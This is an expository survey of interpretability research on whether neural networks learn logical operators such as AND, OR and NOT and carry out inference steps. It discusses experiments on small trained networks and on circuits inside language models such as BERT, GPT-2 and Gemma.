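Running the same search on an untrained network measures how much the map can achieve by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this control and also suggests using partly trained or partly randomised networks. The control immediately exposes the flexible maps of 2025. But the paper calls it a low bar, and it may miss the false carry variable, because training could have produced both of the directions that the map joined.

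Testing on new inputs helps if they differ in relevant ways from the inputs used for fitting. The flexible maps for the mango task worked on unseen sentences, but their IIA was low when the sentences used names that had not appeared during fitting. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable. Truth functions leave less room for this test because they have so few inputs. If a map is fitted to all eight inputs of the AND–OR example, no new inputs remain for testing. The false features in *Parasite Features* also passed tests on held-out examples, since a consistent but irrelevant difference between inputs carries over to new ones.

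Comparing rival algorithms can reveal that a part carries something simpler than the proposed variable, such as x₁ instead of x₁ AND x₂. The comparison works only if the rivals predict different outputs for some interventions and the map isn't biased toward one of them. For example, even flexible maps scored about 50% for the algorithm that stores w in the equality task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, because the activations seemed to contain the identity of w. A rival may therefore score low because the search was too limited.

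### Several criteria, or several explanations

Combining criteria is more promising because different tests catch different errors. In the addition experiment, the false carry passed the interchange test but failed the ablation test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to account for the whole network state and justify leaving out any component. They found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

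It also matters whether an intervention produces activity that the network could reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push activity outside its normal range. This can be harmless, or it can activate pathways that the network does not normally use. They reduced the problem by penalising unusual activity while fitting the map, but only in simple settings, and they had no general way to identify the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such a method is hard to check because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Staying within the normal range is not enough, because a false feature can move activity to a state that the model reaches naturally on other inputs.

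One can also accept that several explanations are equally good. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different quantities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so reliably may be enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) clarifies a limitation of this position, which is that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions even though their agreement doesn't show where each variable is located. An explanation supported only by such agreement may describe the network's overall behavior, but it cannot identify one part as the AND module.

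Evidence can support a claim about an operator even when several explanations pass the tests. If all of them include x₁ AND x₂ as an intermediate value, the claim that the network computes AND does not depend on which explanation is correct. If some of them do not include it, the evidence does not yet show that the network computes AND.

### Tests for a claimed match

- **Interchange:** Copying the part changes the answer whenever the algorithm predicts a change, and leaves it the same otherwise. The score is well above that of a part with no effect.
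- **Simple map:** The result holds with a map too simple to perform the operation itself.
- **Untrained control:** The same search fails on networks with random weights.
- **New values:** The map still works on values that were not used to fit it, where the operator allows such a test.
- **Rivals:** Parts that carry only an input, or only the final answer, cannot explain the results equally well.
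- **Ablation:** Removing the part damages the operation, after allowing for possible backups, and spares unrelated abilities.
- **Normal operation:** The part takes the relevant values on ordinary inputs, and those values lead to the predicted answers without any intervention.
- **Agreement:** Every other explanation that passes these tests contains the same operator.

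## Do networks trained on truth values build AND, OR and NOT?

Truth functions are the easiest operators to look for because one can write down exactly which weights would compute them. Researchers can then train a network only on a formula's truth value and compare the network's weights with the hand-written ones.

### Logic gates from ReLU neurons

A ReLU neuron adds a constant called the bias to its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. For inputs of 0 or 1, *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) gives exact formulas for the basic gates:

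- AND: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- NOT: ReLU(1 − x)
- NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0: ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- OR, which is the NOT of NOR: ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂))

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | AND | NOR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An exact OR takes two neurons, one feeding into the other. If any positive number counts as true, the sum x₁ + x₂ also works as an OR, so AND and this rough OR differ only in the bias. An AND of k inputs needs a bias of −(k − 1).

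AND, OR and NOT gates can be combined to compute any truth function. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), on the early neuron models of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, gives the standard recipe. It uses one AND for each row of the truth table where the answer is 1, puts a NOT on every input that is 0 in that row, and joins the ANDs with an OR. The table network for the XOR chain is built this way. The number of rows doubles with each added input, so although the recipe proves that a network exists for any truth function, it doesn't prove that a small one does.

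Another approach is to learn the gates before the weights. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, infer a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from part of a truth table and then translate it into a ReLU network, so the network's operators are known by construction. These networks were more accurate than ordinarily trained ones in several settings, including some with little data, and less accurate in others.

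Ordinary training rarely produces neurons that behave like logic gates. In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) trained dense networks to complete truth tables and checked how many hidden neurons took at most two values over all possible inputs, as a gate would. Only about 10% did, although the networks were about as accurate as a model made entirely of gates. However, this test is a poor guide to whether a network computes AND. A neuron that only copies the input x₁ passes, and because the test covers one neuron at a time, it would miss an AND spread over several neurons.

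### Eight ANDs in sixteen neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found ANDs of exactly this kind. They trained a dense network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and a single output neuron on the formula

(x₃ ∧ x₁₁) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₁₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₆) ∨ (x₀ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₁₂) ∨ (x₇ ∧ x₁₅) ∨ (x₈ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₁₄),

where ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. Each variable appears in exactly one pair. The network saw 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six variables true, and the formula was true for about half of them. The only target was the truth value of the whole formula, so nothing in the training identified the pairs.

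The hidden neurons fall into two groups, according to the sign of their connection to the output. Activity in a positive neuron raises the output and is evidence that the formula is true, while activity in a negative neuron lowers the output.

Among the positive neurons, the two variables of a pair have almost identical weights. Variables 3 and 11 both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, variables 9 and 13 on neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, and variables 5 and 12 on neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. Adler and colleagues call such a set of neurons a code, and they call computing with codes feature channel coding. Both variables of a pair feed into the same neurons, so each neuron in the code for variables 3 and 11 computes ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b). This is the AND gate from the table, except that training chooses the weights and the bias, so b need not be exactly 1.

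The codes overlap, so the neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 4 responds to four of the eight pairs, including (x₃, x₁₁) and (x₀, x₄). It therefore reacts to x₃ and x₄ together much as it does to x₃ and x₁₁, although x₃ and x₄ together do not make the formula true. The network can still distinguish the two combinations because x₃ and x₄ share only two neurons (0 and 4), while x₃ and x₁₁ share six.

In an idealised version, every weight in a code is 1, all other first-layer weights are 0 and every bias is −1. With x₃ and x₁₁ true, six neurons have an activity of 1, for a total of 6. With x₃ and x₄ true, the total is 2. But if x₃, x₅ and x₉ are true, one from each of three pairs, the overlaps also add up to 6, even though the formula is false. Overlapping codes therefore need something to offset false signals.

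The negative neurons provide part of this. They tend to have opposite weights for the two variables of a pair, so the variables cancel when both are true, but one alone can activate the neuron. Neuron 3, for example, has positive weights for x₃ and x₄ and a negative weight for x₁₁. It is strongly active when x₃ and x₄ are true, which offsets the signal from neurons 0 and 4, and much less active when x₃ and x₁₁ are true. Negative neurons are essential in this network because its output neuron has no bias and nothing else can push the output below zero.

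The positive neurons compute approximate ANDs, and the output neuron combines them with an approximate OR. The negative neurons compute something closer to XOR, which the textbook formula does not contain.

### Why one AND occupies several neurons

The network had two hidden neurons for every AND, so it could have computed each AND in a separate neuron, but it learned overlapping codes instead. Adler and colleagues suggest this happened because many more solutions use overlapping codes than separate neurons, so gradient descent is more likely to find one. They have not tested this directly, but it fits Qian and colleagues' argument that networks learn mixed solutions by default and modular ones only under additional pressure.

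Overlapping codes can in principle save neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a layer that computes many more pairwise ANDs than it has neurons. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains, each neuron in this construction connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of those inputs are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair shows whether both are on. This works if only a few inputs are on at once, because other active inputs can also make those neurons fire.

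Trained networks do not necessarily learn this construction. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to output the AND of every pair of inputs. Even with this direct training, no AND had its own neuron, and every neuron contributed to every output. This solution was more efficient than the theoretical ones when the inputs were not very sparse.

### Reading the formula from the weights

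Adler and colleagues could usually recover the whole formula from the first-layer weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight, then paired each variable with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. Absolute values help because the weights of a pair match in the positive neurons but tend to have opposite signs in the negative ones. When the network had enough training data to make few errors on new inputs, the method found nearly all the pairs. However, they assumed that the formula consists of pairs joined by AND, so the method identifies the pairs but can't show which operator joins them.

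The bias gives some evidence about the operator. In ten networks trained on ANDs, the positive neurons had an average bias of −0.61. In ten trained on a single OR of all the variables, the average was 0.008. The gate formulas predict this difference.

Another experiment tested whether the codes carry the individual ANDs or only the final answer. A network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons had to report whether the input contained four 1s in a row, but not where. This task is an OR of four-way ANDs, one for each starting position. On average, about 13 positive neurons coded for each position, and all of them had the negative bias that an AND needs. The researchers identified every position correctly for 83% of inputs using only the activity of the positive neurons. The network therefore kept track of which AND was true, although it was trained only to give the yes-or-no answer. Its own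 answers had error rates of about 1 to 2%, compared with 7 to 8% for those the researchers decoded, so the decoded codes are not the whole computation.

These networks have no separate part for NOT. In one network trained on clauses (the groups that the formula joins) with three ordinary variables and one negated variable, the negated variable had negative weights on the clause's code. For the clause x₈ ∧ x₁₇ ∧ x₂₀ ∧ ¬x₂₈, where ¬ means NOT, the output was 0.9999 when x₈, x₁₇ and x₂₀ were true and x₂₈ was false. When x₂₈ was also true, it suppressed the positive neurons, activated the negative ones and lowered the output to 0.0015.

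Most of this evidence comes from the weights and from ordinary runs of the network. It explains how the parts produce the answer, which a probe cannot do, but it includes no interchange interventions on the codes. Removing a code would also damage other ANDs, because the codes share neurons. The ANDs are therefore real operations, but they are not modules in the sense of parts that can be removed separately.

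### More clauses than neurons

Adler and colleagues then increased the number of clauses until the networks failed. The formulas had 32 variables and between 2 and 64 clauses, each an AND of four variables. The networks had 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. At all three network sizes, training error began to rise when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons.

The researchers counted the positive neurons that had positive weights for all four variables of a clause. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 such neurons, compared with about two expected by chance. The count fell as the number of clauses grew, and errors appeared once it dropped below about 1.5 to 2.

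A short calculation explains where this happens. Let there be j neurons, ℓ inputs and k clauses. About half of the neurons are positive, and about half of their weights are positive, which gives jℓ/4 positive weights. Each coding neuron uses four of them per clause, so the number available for each clause is

(jℓ/4) / (4k) = jℓ / (16k).

With 32 inputs this equals 2j/k, which is 2 when there are as many clauses as neurons. The calculation ignores overlap between clauses and relies on the observation that positive and negative weights are equally common. Networks trained on two-variable clauses, which overlap more, can handle many more clauses.

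When the codes no longer fit, the networks make more errors instead of switching to another way of computing the formula. They seem to have no "Plan B", as Adler and colleagues put it. This is further evidence that the networks were using the codes to compute the formula.

### An AND of ORs, learned as something else

So far, the network has roughly matched the formula, computing ANDs in the hidden layer and an OR at the output. Adler and colleagues therefore expected a network trained on an AND of ORs to compute the ORs first. They tested this on a formula of eight clauses, beginning (x₃ ∨ x₁₁) ∧ (x₉ ∨ x₁₂), again with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons.

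The network did something different. Most of its hidden neurons were negative, and the variables of each clause shared negative weights on a code, usually with a positive bias. Each neuron in the code for the first clause therefore computes roughly ReLU(b − x₃ − x₁₁), which is active when x₃ and x₁₁ are both false. If the signal from any clause is strong enough, the output becomes false. If none is, small positive contributions from the other neurons make it true. In logical notation, the network computes

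¬[(¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₁₁) ∨ (¬x₉ ∧ ¬x₁₂) ∨ …].

This formula always has the same truth value as the original. By De Morgan's law, "P or Q" is false exactly when P and Q are both false, so an AND of ORs is true exactly when no clause has both its variables false. The network therefore computes the specified truth function using different operators from the original formula's. Someone who knew only that the network gave correct answers would have wrongly predicted ORs in the hidden layer and an AND at the output.

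The mismatch depends partly on labels. Each code computes NOR, the first step of the exact OR gate. If a researcher decides that an inactive code stands for "true", the same code computes OR, and the output neuron computes AND. An interchange intervention cannot distinguish between these readings, because a value and its opposite carry the same information. This is partly why Méloux and colleagues found so many gate interpretations of a small XOR network. Under either labeling, the hidden neurons become active when variables are false.

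Adler and colleagues think that networks may tend to learn formulas as an OR of ANDs. The training data could also explain the result, because the hidden neurons in both experiments detect the rarer event. In this experiment, each variable was true 75% of the time, so a pair of false variables was rare. In the earlier one, at most six of the 16 variables were true, so a pair of true variables was rare. Training on the same formula with a different mixture of inputs would help to separate the two explanations.

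### Addition with two neurons

Adding binary numbers also requires logic. At each position, a textbook circuit takes two bits, a and b, and the carry c from the previous position, and computes

output = (a XOR b) XOR c
new carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)).

Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained a recurrent network with two hidden tanh neurons to add binary numbers, starting from the last digit. Each output bit had a target, which is more guidance than a target for the final answer alone, but the carry had none. The loss was zero when the network gave the correct bit a probability between 0.90 and 0.98. It penalised lower confidence, and also higher confidence to keep the neurons from saturating.

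Training on all 256 sums of two four-bit numbers eventually brought the loss to zero. The trained networks made no errors on sums of numbers with up to 14 bits or on long random sequences. Anselmi then adjusted some trained weights by hand to get a simpler network:

h₁ = tanh(0.25S + Z − 0.7)
h₂ = tanh(−2.25S − 8.75Z + 3.5)

Here S is a + b, and Z is −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂ from the previous step. The output bit is 1 if 4h₁ + h₂ + 1 is positive. For 1 + 1, with Z starting at 0, the network runs as follows:

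| Bits | Z before | h₁ | h₂ | 4h₁ + h₂ + 1 | Output bit | Z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | −0.197 | −0.762 | −0.551 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.269 | −0.406 | 0.815 | 0.192 | 1 | −0.042 |

The outputs, read from last to first, are 10, which is 2 in binary. Z stores the carry, with values between −0.058 and 0.015 for a carry of 0 and between 0.21 and 0.283 for a carry of 1. Anselmi proved that if Z starts in either range, every possible input produces the correct output and moves Z into the correct range for the next carry. The network can therefore add numbers of any length, even after any sufficiently small change to its weights. The proof applies to the adjusted network, not to every trained one.

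The carry is a very clear example of an intermediate value that has no training target, but the network doesn't contain the gates of the textbook circuit. The bits a and b enter only as their sum, so no neuron computes a AND b or a XOR b separately. The same two neurons produce the new carry whether it equals a AND b (when the old carry is 0) or a OR b (when the old carry is 1).

Anselmi also constructed a three-neuron solution that is easier to interpret. Its neurons test whether the total of the two bits and the carry is at least 1, at least 2 or at least 3. The second test gives the new carry, and the output is 1 when the total is odd. The first test is equivalent to an OR of the three values and the third to an AND, but the network computes them by counting.

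### Units built to compute AND

If networks do not build clean gates, researchers can supply them and see whether training uses them. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) did this in a 125-million-parameter language model trained on next-token prediction. Each transformer layer contains a small dense network, and Oskin gave a quarter of that network's parameter budget to special units. Each unit computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B").

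The model predicted text about as well as an ordinary one of the same size, but it rarely used its gates to combine two operands. If B stays at 0.5, both outputs equal A/2, and the unit behaves like an ordinary neuron with one operand. In the first layer, B barely varied between tokens in 221 of the 257 active units. Fewer than ten of the model's 4,608 units met a strict test for using both operands, and almost all of those were in the first layer. In the clearest case, A responded to common tokens such as commas and "the", and B separated these from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing this unit barely changed the model's predictions, because other units carried the same distinction.

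The same kind of unit behaved differently in small networks that had to output the parity of seven to nine bits. As the networks began to solve the task, the share of units that used both operands jumped from 0.6% to 47.5%, on average over 15 runs. Multiplying units suit parity because it can be written as a product. Oskin concludes that a network keeps the logic that its objective rewards. The language model result comes from a single training run, but the contrast shows that a part designed as an AND gate need not work as one after training, so its label is no better evidence of its function than the labels that Fodor and Pylyshyn put on their nodes.

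### Logical descriptions of a network's outputs

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) describe a network's outputs as a sum of AND and OR terms, without examining its units. They divide one input into about ten parts, such as phrases or patches of an image, and record the network's output for every combination of masked and unmasked parts. An AND term adds its weight to the sum when all the parts in a particular set are unmasked, and an OR term does so when at least one is. They then look for small weights that reproduce all the recorded outputs within a chosen tolerance.

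An input with ten parts has 1,024 combinations of parts and about 2,000 possible terms. In image classifiers, language models and a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, only about 10 to 79 terms per input had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs with an average R² of 0.997. Many terms also recurred, and for one image classifier, a list of 100 common terms covered 83% of the noticeable terms found in pictures of faces with glasses.

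Weighted sums of AND terms can reproduce any function of on/off parts, so a close fit would be unsurprising if the method could use every term. For example, x₁ XOR x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ ∧ x₂). The fit is informative because it needs so few terms. Zhang and colleagues explain this by two conditions: on average, the network's confidence rises as more parts become visible, and it rises smoothly. Both conditions concern only outputs, so networks that work very differently inside can meet them.

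For the same reason, the terms cannot locate an operator inside a network. Only one of the two hand-built networks for the XOR chain computes the intermediate value z, but both give the same outputs. If masking a bit means setting it to 0, they therefore have exactly the same description:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁ ∧ x₂) − 2(x₁ ∧ x₃) − 2(x₂ ∧ x₃) + 4(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃).

Adding OR terms would not help, because any description computed from the outputs alone must be the same for both. Zhang and colleagues accept that their terms describe the whole network rather than particular neurons, and that the description is "not fully equivalent" to the function the network computes. They also use a different kind of AND, which means that two phrases or patches jointly affect the output when both are visible. This can happen even if the network represents neither as a statement that could be true or false.

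## Do networks carry out the inference steps that logic describes?

The networks trained on formulas received truth values as inputs, but an inference starts from statements, so a network first has to find the relevant statements and work out how they are related. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from transformers rather than dense networks. Most of these transformers had already learned from large amounts of text, which contains many arguments with their steps written out.

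### Natural logic

Natural logic draws inferences directly from the words of a sentence, without translating it into formulas. It compares two sentences phrase by phrase to determine which phrase entails the other and how the surrounding words affect that relation. For example, all flowers are plants, so "The three children are holding flowers" entails "The three children are holding plants". Negation reverses the direction, so "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not vice versa.

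An algorithm for such pairs needs one intermediate value, the relation between the two words that differ. This relation is the answer unless the pair contains "not", which reverses it.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested whether the pretrained language model BERT learns to work this way. They wrote 2,678 pairs of this kind, 1,202 with "not". They first trained BERT on a large general collection of sentence pairs, only 38 of which had a negation in both sentences. BERT correctly classified 94.4% of the new pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of those with "not", so it had learned how the words were related but not that negation reverses the relation.

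The researchers then trained the model further on some of the negated pairs and tested it on others, whose differing words had not appeared under negation in training. It was 90.0% accurate, so it had not just memorised an answer for each pair of words. This accuracy depended on pretraining, since a version that started from random weights and trained only on the negated pairs reached 62.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

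After pretraining, the only labels were for whole sentence pairs. But when a pair contains no "not", its label is the same as the word relation, so these pairs supply the intermediate value, much as short questions do when a network trains on a mixture of easy and hard examples.

### How partial is "partially"?

Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the word relation as an intermediate value by copying activations from one sentence pair into another, a method called an interchange intervention. If the copied activations carry the word relation, the answer should flip when the two pairs have different relations and stay the same otherwise. They chose the most promising of 36 candidate positions, which was in the third layer above the differing word of the second sentence. They then tried all roughly seven million combinations of two examples.

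The researchers looked for subsets of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. The four they reported contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. "Partially embed" therefore refers to 3.7% of the data for the largest subset and 9.1% for all four together.

These percentages are not success rates for individual swaps, because a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same subset. If 90% of pairs behaved as predicted and the failures were scattered at random, the largest perfect subset would contain only about 75 examples. The researchers calculated that subsets of more than 20 examples would almost never occur if each swap had a random effect. However, this is too weak a comparison, because two examples with the same word relation would pass the test even if the position had no effect. The informative swaps are those between examples with different relations, and each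 subset contained many of them.

The data contain 69 more specific words, such as "flowers" in the example, and the largest subset covers only 13 of them. A formal rule would treat all the words alike, so this looks more like a rule with a limited range. But the search could have missed part of the mechanism. It tested only one position exhaustively, and BERT might store the relation in different places for different words, or in a subspace this method could not isolate.

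### Sentences with several quantifiers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to harder sentences with words such as "every", "some", "no" and "not every". For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". Here natural logic works up a tree, combining the relations between small phrases into relations between larger ones until it reaches the relation between the two sentences.

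BERT classified 88.5% of the test pairs correctly. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, started from random weights and classified 46.3% correctly, although both networks had learned the training pairs almost perfectly.

For every pair of sentences, the researchers added training examples made from its matching phrases, each labelled with the relation between them. These relations are exactly the intermediate values of the natural logic algorithm, so the experiment is evidence about what a network does when trained with intermediate labels as well as final answers. When the researchers left out the extra examples, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%, which suggests that final answers alone were not enough for this task.

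In the interchange tests, the researchers took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network classified correctly and tested one phrase relation at a time. For almost all the relations, they found a substantial subset of the pairs on which BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts. The subsets for the LSTM were much smaller. Because each test covered a single relation, the results do not show that BERT computes the whole tree in order.

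In BERT, a probe could identify the relation between the two object phrases (such as "bread" and "stale bread") at nearly every position tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Another way to study inference is to train a small transformer from scratch on a task that consists only of inference. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained one to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, then names a goal and the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal. If one reads each edge A→B as "if A, then B", the path is a chain of conditionals that leads to the goal.

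Training used next-token prediction with every node on the path as a target, so the loss covered each step of the written solution, not just the final answer. But at a fork, the model had to choose the next node before writing the rest of the path, and it had no targets for the lookups inside its layers. The model, which had six layers with one attention head each, wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

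The network learned backward chaining, a standard technique in symbolic AI that starts from the goal and looks for a rule that leads to it. Suppose the root is 3, the goal is 11, and the edges include 3→8, 8→5 and 5→11.

1. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position for 11 also holds 5. It also copies the goal, 11, to the position where the model will write its answer.
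2. The head in the second layer finds the edge that ends in 11 and copies its start, 5, to the answer position.
3. The third layer finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies 8.
4. The fourth layer finds the edge that ends in 8 and copies 3. This is the root, so the next node on the path is 8.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the later layers deduction heads. Each climbs one edge, so a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, which is five in this case. A symbolic program could repeat the same step as often as necessary, but the transformer has to learn the step again in every layer. Csordás and colleagues described this obstacle to reuse.

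To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance from the goal. If the head in layer 3 contributes only the node two edges above the goal, this replacement should make no difference. The model kept almost all of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

For longer paths, the model uses spare positions in the input, such as commas, to climb from other nodes in the tree at the same time. It then joins the pieces at the answer position. Replacing the activations at these spare positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but it clearly changed the model's choices on longer ones. The last two layers also raise the scores of nodes directly below the current one, unless they are dead ends. This is a guess about which way to go rather than a deduction, and it helps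 when the goal is too far to reach.

A deduction head comes closer than any other part in these studies to applying one inference step to many different statements. But the step is a lookup, and the same head could find an ancestor in a family tree. Each edge also has only one condition, so the model never has to combine two facts with AND or OR.

### Implications in a prompt

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave pretrained language models problems that require logical inference. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The prompt also states that A and D are true and B is false, then asks whether C is true.

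After a few solved examples, the model should write a short proof that starts with "A is true". The researchers studied the model just before it writes the first word of this proof. To write "A", the model must find the rule about C, find the facts that the rule needs and choose which one to mention, all without written steps to help it. If the question is about E instead, the first word should be "D".

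They used this difference to find the important attention heads. For each head, they copied the activation from a run on the question about E into a run on the question about C and measured how far the model's preference moved from A towards D. In Gemma-2-9B, which solves about 83% of the "or" problems, they found four kinds of head:

- **Rule-locating heads** look from the variable in the question to the rule that has it as a conclusion.
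- **Mover heads** carry this information to the position where the answer begins.
- **Fact-processing heads** look at the facts that the rule needs.
- **Decision heads** look at the variable that the proof should mention first.

The researchers then left only the 13 heads of the circuit free to respond to the actual question. They fixed all the other heads, from the question onwards, at their activations from the run on the other question. The table gives the model's preference for the correct word as a share of its normal preference. A negative value means the model preferred the answer to the other question.

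| Heads free to respond | Share of normal preference |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except mover heads | −0.40 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 |
| None | −1.00 |

Each of the four groups is therefore necessary, and together they account for nearly all the difference between the two questions. Mistral-7B has a similar circuit. Both models reuse some of the heads when they write the rule into their proofs.

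None of these heads is specific to an operator, but the experiments on these two models could not have found such a head because they used only problems with "or". A model can solve most of these problems by naming a true fact that belongs to the right rule, without representing the operator.

### Heads that respond to "and" and "or"

The larger Gemma-2-27B had to solve problems with both operators, so Hong and colleagues could change "or" to "and" and leave everything else the same. They always made one of the two facts true and the other false. The proof should start with the true fact for "or", because one true condition is enough, and with the false fact for "and", because one false condition blocks the rule.

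Two heads in the same layer attended to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule and strongly influenced the decision heads. This is the best evidence in these studies that a language model has parts that deal with operators. But each head responded to both operators, so neither is specific to AND or OR. Both heads also attended to the relevant facts. The researchers describe their analysis of this model as less thorough than their analysis of the smaller models.

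The same researchers trained a transformer from scratch that shows how a network can use the operator without a separate part for each operator. It had three layers of attention heads and none of the small dense networks that transformer layers normally contain. It learned to predict complete proofs one token at a time, so its training targets included the written steps. It solved every test problem.

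The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the first word of the proof from the second layer's activity. For "or" problems, the classifier always picked a variable that was true, and for "and" problems, one that was false, but not necessarily one from the right rule. The third layer then narrowed the choice to the variables in that rule. When the researchers replaced the second layer's activity at the answer position with activity from the same problem with the opposite operator, accuracy fell from 100% to about 71%. The network therefore uses the operator to decide which truth value to look for, and it finds the fact that determines the answer rather than computing a new truth value from two others.

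### Syllogisms and beliefs

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied the syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C." They gave GPT-2 Medium everything except the last letter and checked whether it scored C higher than B. The middle term, B, links the two premises but does not belong in the conclusion.

The circuit they found works by correcting a mistake:

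1. Early heads notice that "all A are" has occurred before and was followed by B, so they favour B.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in a later layer lowers the score of B.
4. Further heads copy C to the end, and C overtakes B.

The model lost its preference for C when the researchers replaced this circuit's activations with their averages, but kept it when they did the same to all the other heads instead. The circuit is therefore necessary and sufficient for syllogisms with letters.

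A mechanism that suppresses the repeated term gets the right answer here without representing the rule that makes the argument valid. It could also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on 15 forms of syllogism, all valid, so the results do not show whether it would make this error.

The 15 forms still give some evidence of how general the circuit is. The model was at least 60% accurate on four of them, none of which contains a negative premise, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. On the ten forms with "no" or "not", accuracy ranged from 4% to 59%, and the circuit was not sufficient for any.

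The content of the statements matters too. The circuit was sufficient for "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", as it had been with letters, but for "All pilots are people. All people are blond" it was still necessary and no longer sufficient. The researchers also changed the subject of the argument, which should not affect whether C or B is the right ending. This made almost no difference on average with letters, but with words it reduced the preference for the right ending by an average of three times its original size. The effect with words varied widely between examples.

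This is a mechanism whose results depend on content as well as form, one of the alternatives to a formal operator that Loo and colleagues listed. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that the model has learned a reasoning mechanism that transfers between some forms, but has not learned abstract logical primitives.

Larger GPT-2 models, Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters and Llama 3.2 1B had similar patterns of suppression. In Qwen 2.5, suppression occurred at the last position instead. Qwen 2.5 correctly answered almost every syllogism with letters and at least 90% of those with false premises, so not every language model has GPT-2 Medium's weaknesses.

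### Eleven rules in four models

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of logic, with problems involving 11 kinds of rule, including De Morgan's laws, distributivity and commutativity. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", and the model must answer at once with "True" or "False". Some problems take two steps because the model must first work out another variable. The researchers tested two sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

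They first replaced the activations for the facts, the expression or the question with averages, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, so it does not merely follow word order.

They then grouped attention heads by what they attend to:

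- **Splitting heads**, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas that separate the parts of the prompt.
- **Transmission heads**, mostly in middle layers, gather the information in each part at its last token.
- **Fact-retrieval heads**, in middle and late layers, look back from the expression or the question to the words "True" and "False".

To test these roles, the researchers neutralised the top 64 heads of each kind. In Qwen3-14B, when the facts came first, the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one fell by 0.74 for fact-retrieval heads, 0.72 for transmission heads and 0.39 for splitting heads. It rose by 0.04 when they neutralised 64 heads from none of these groups. The division of roles was less clear in the other models. In Llama 3.1, neutralising eight heads did about as much damage as neutralising 64, whatever their role. In Mistral, heads outside the three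 groups also mattered.

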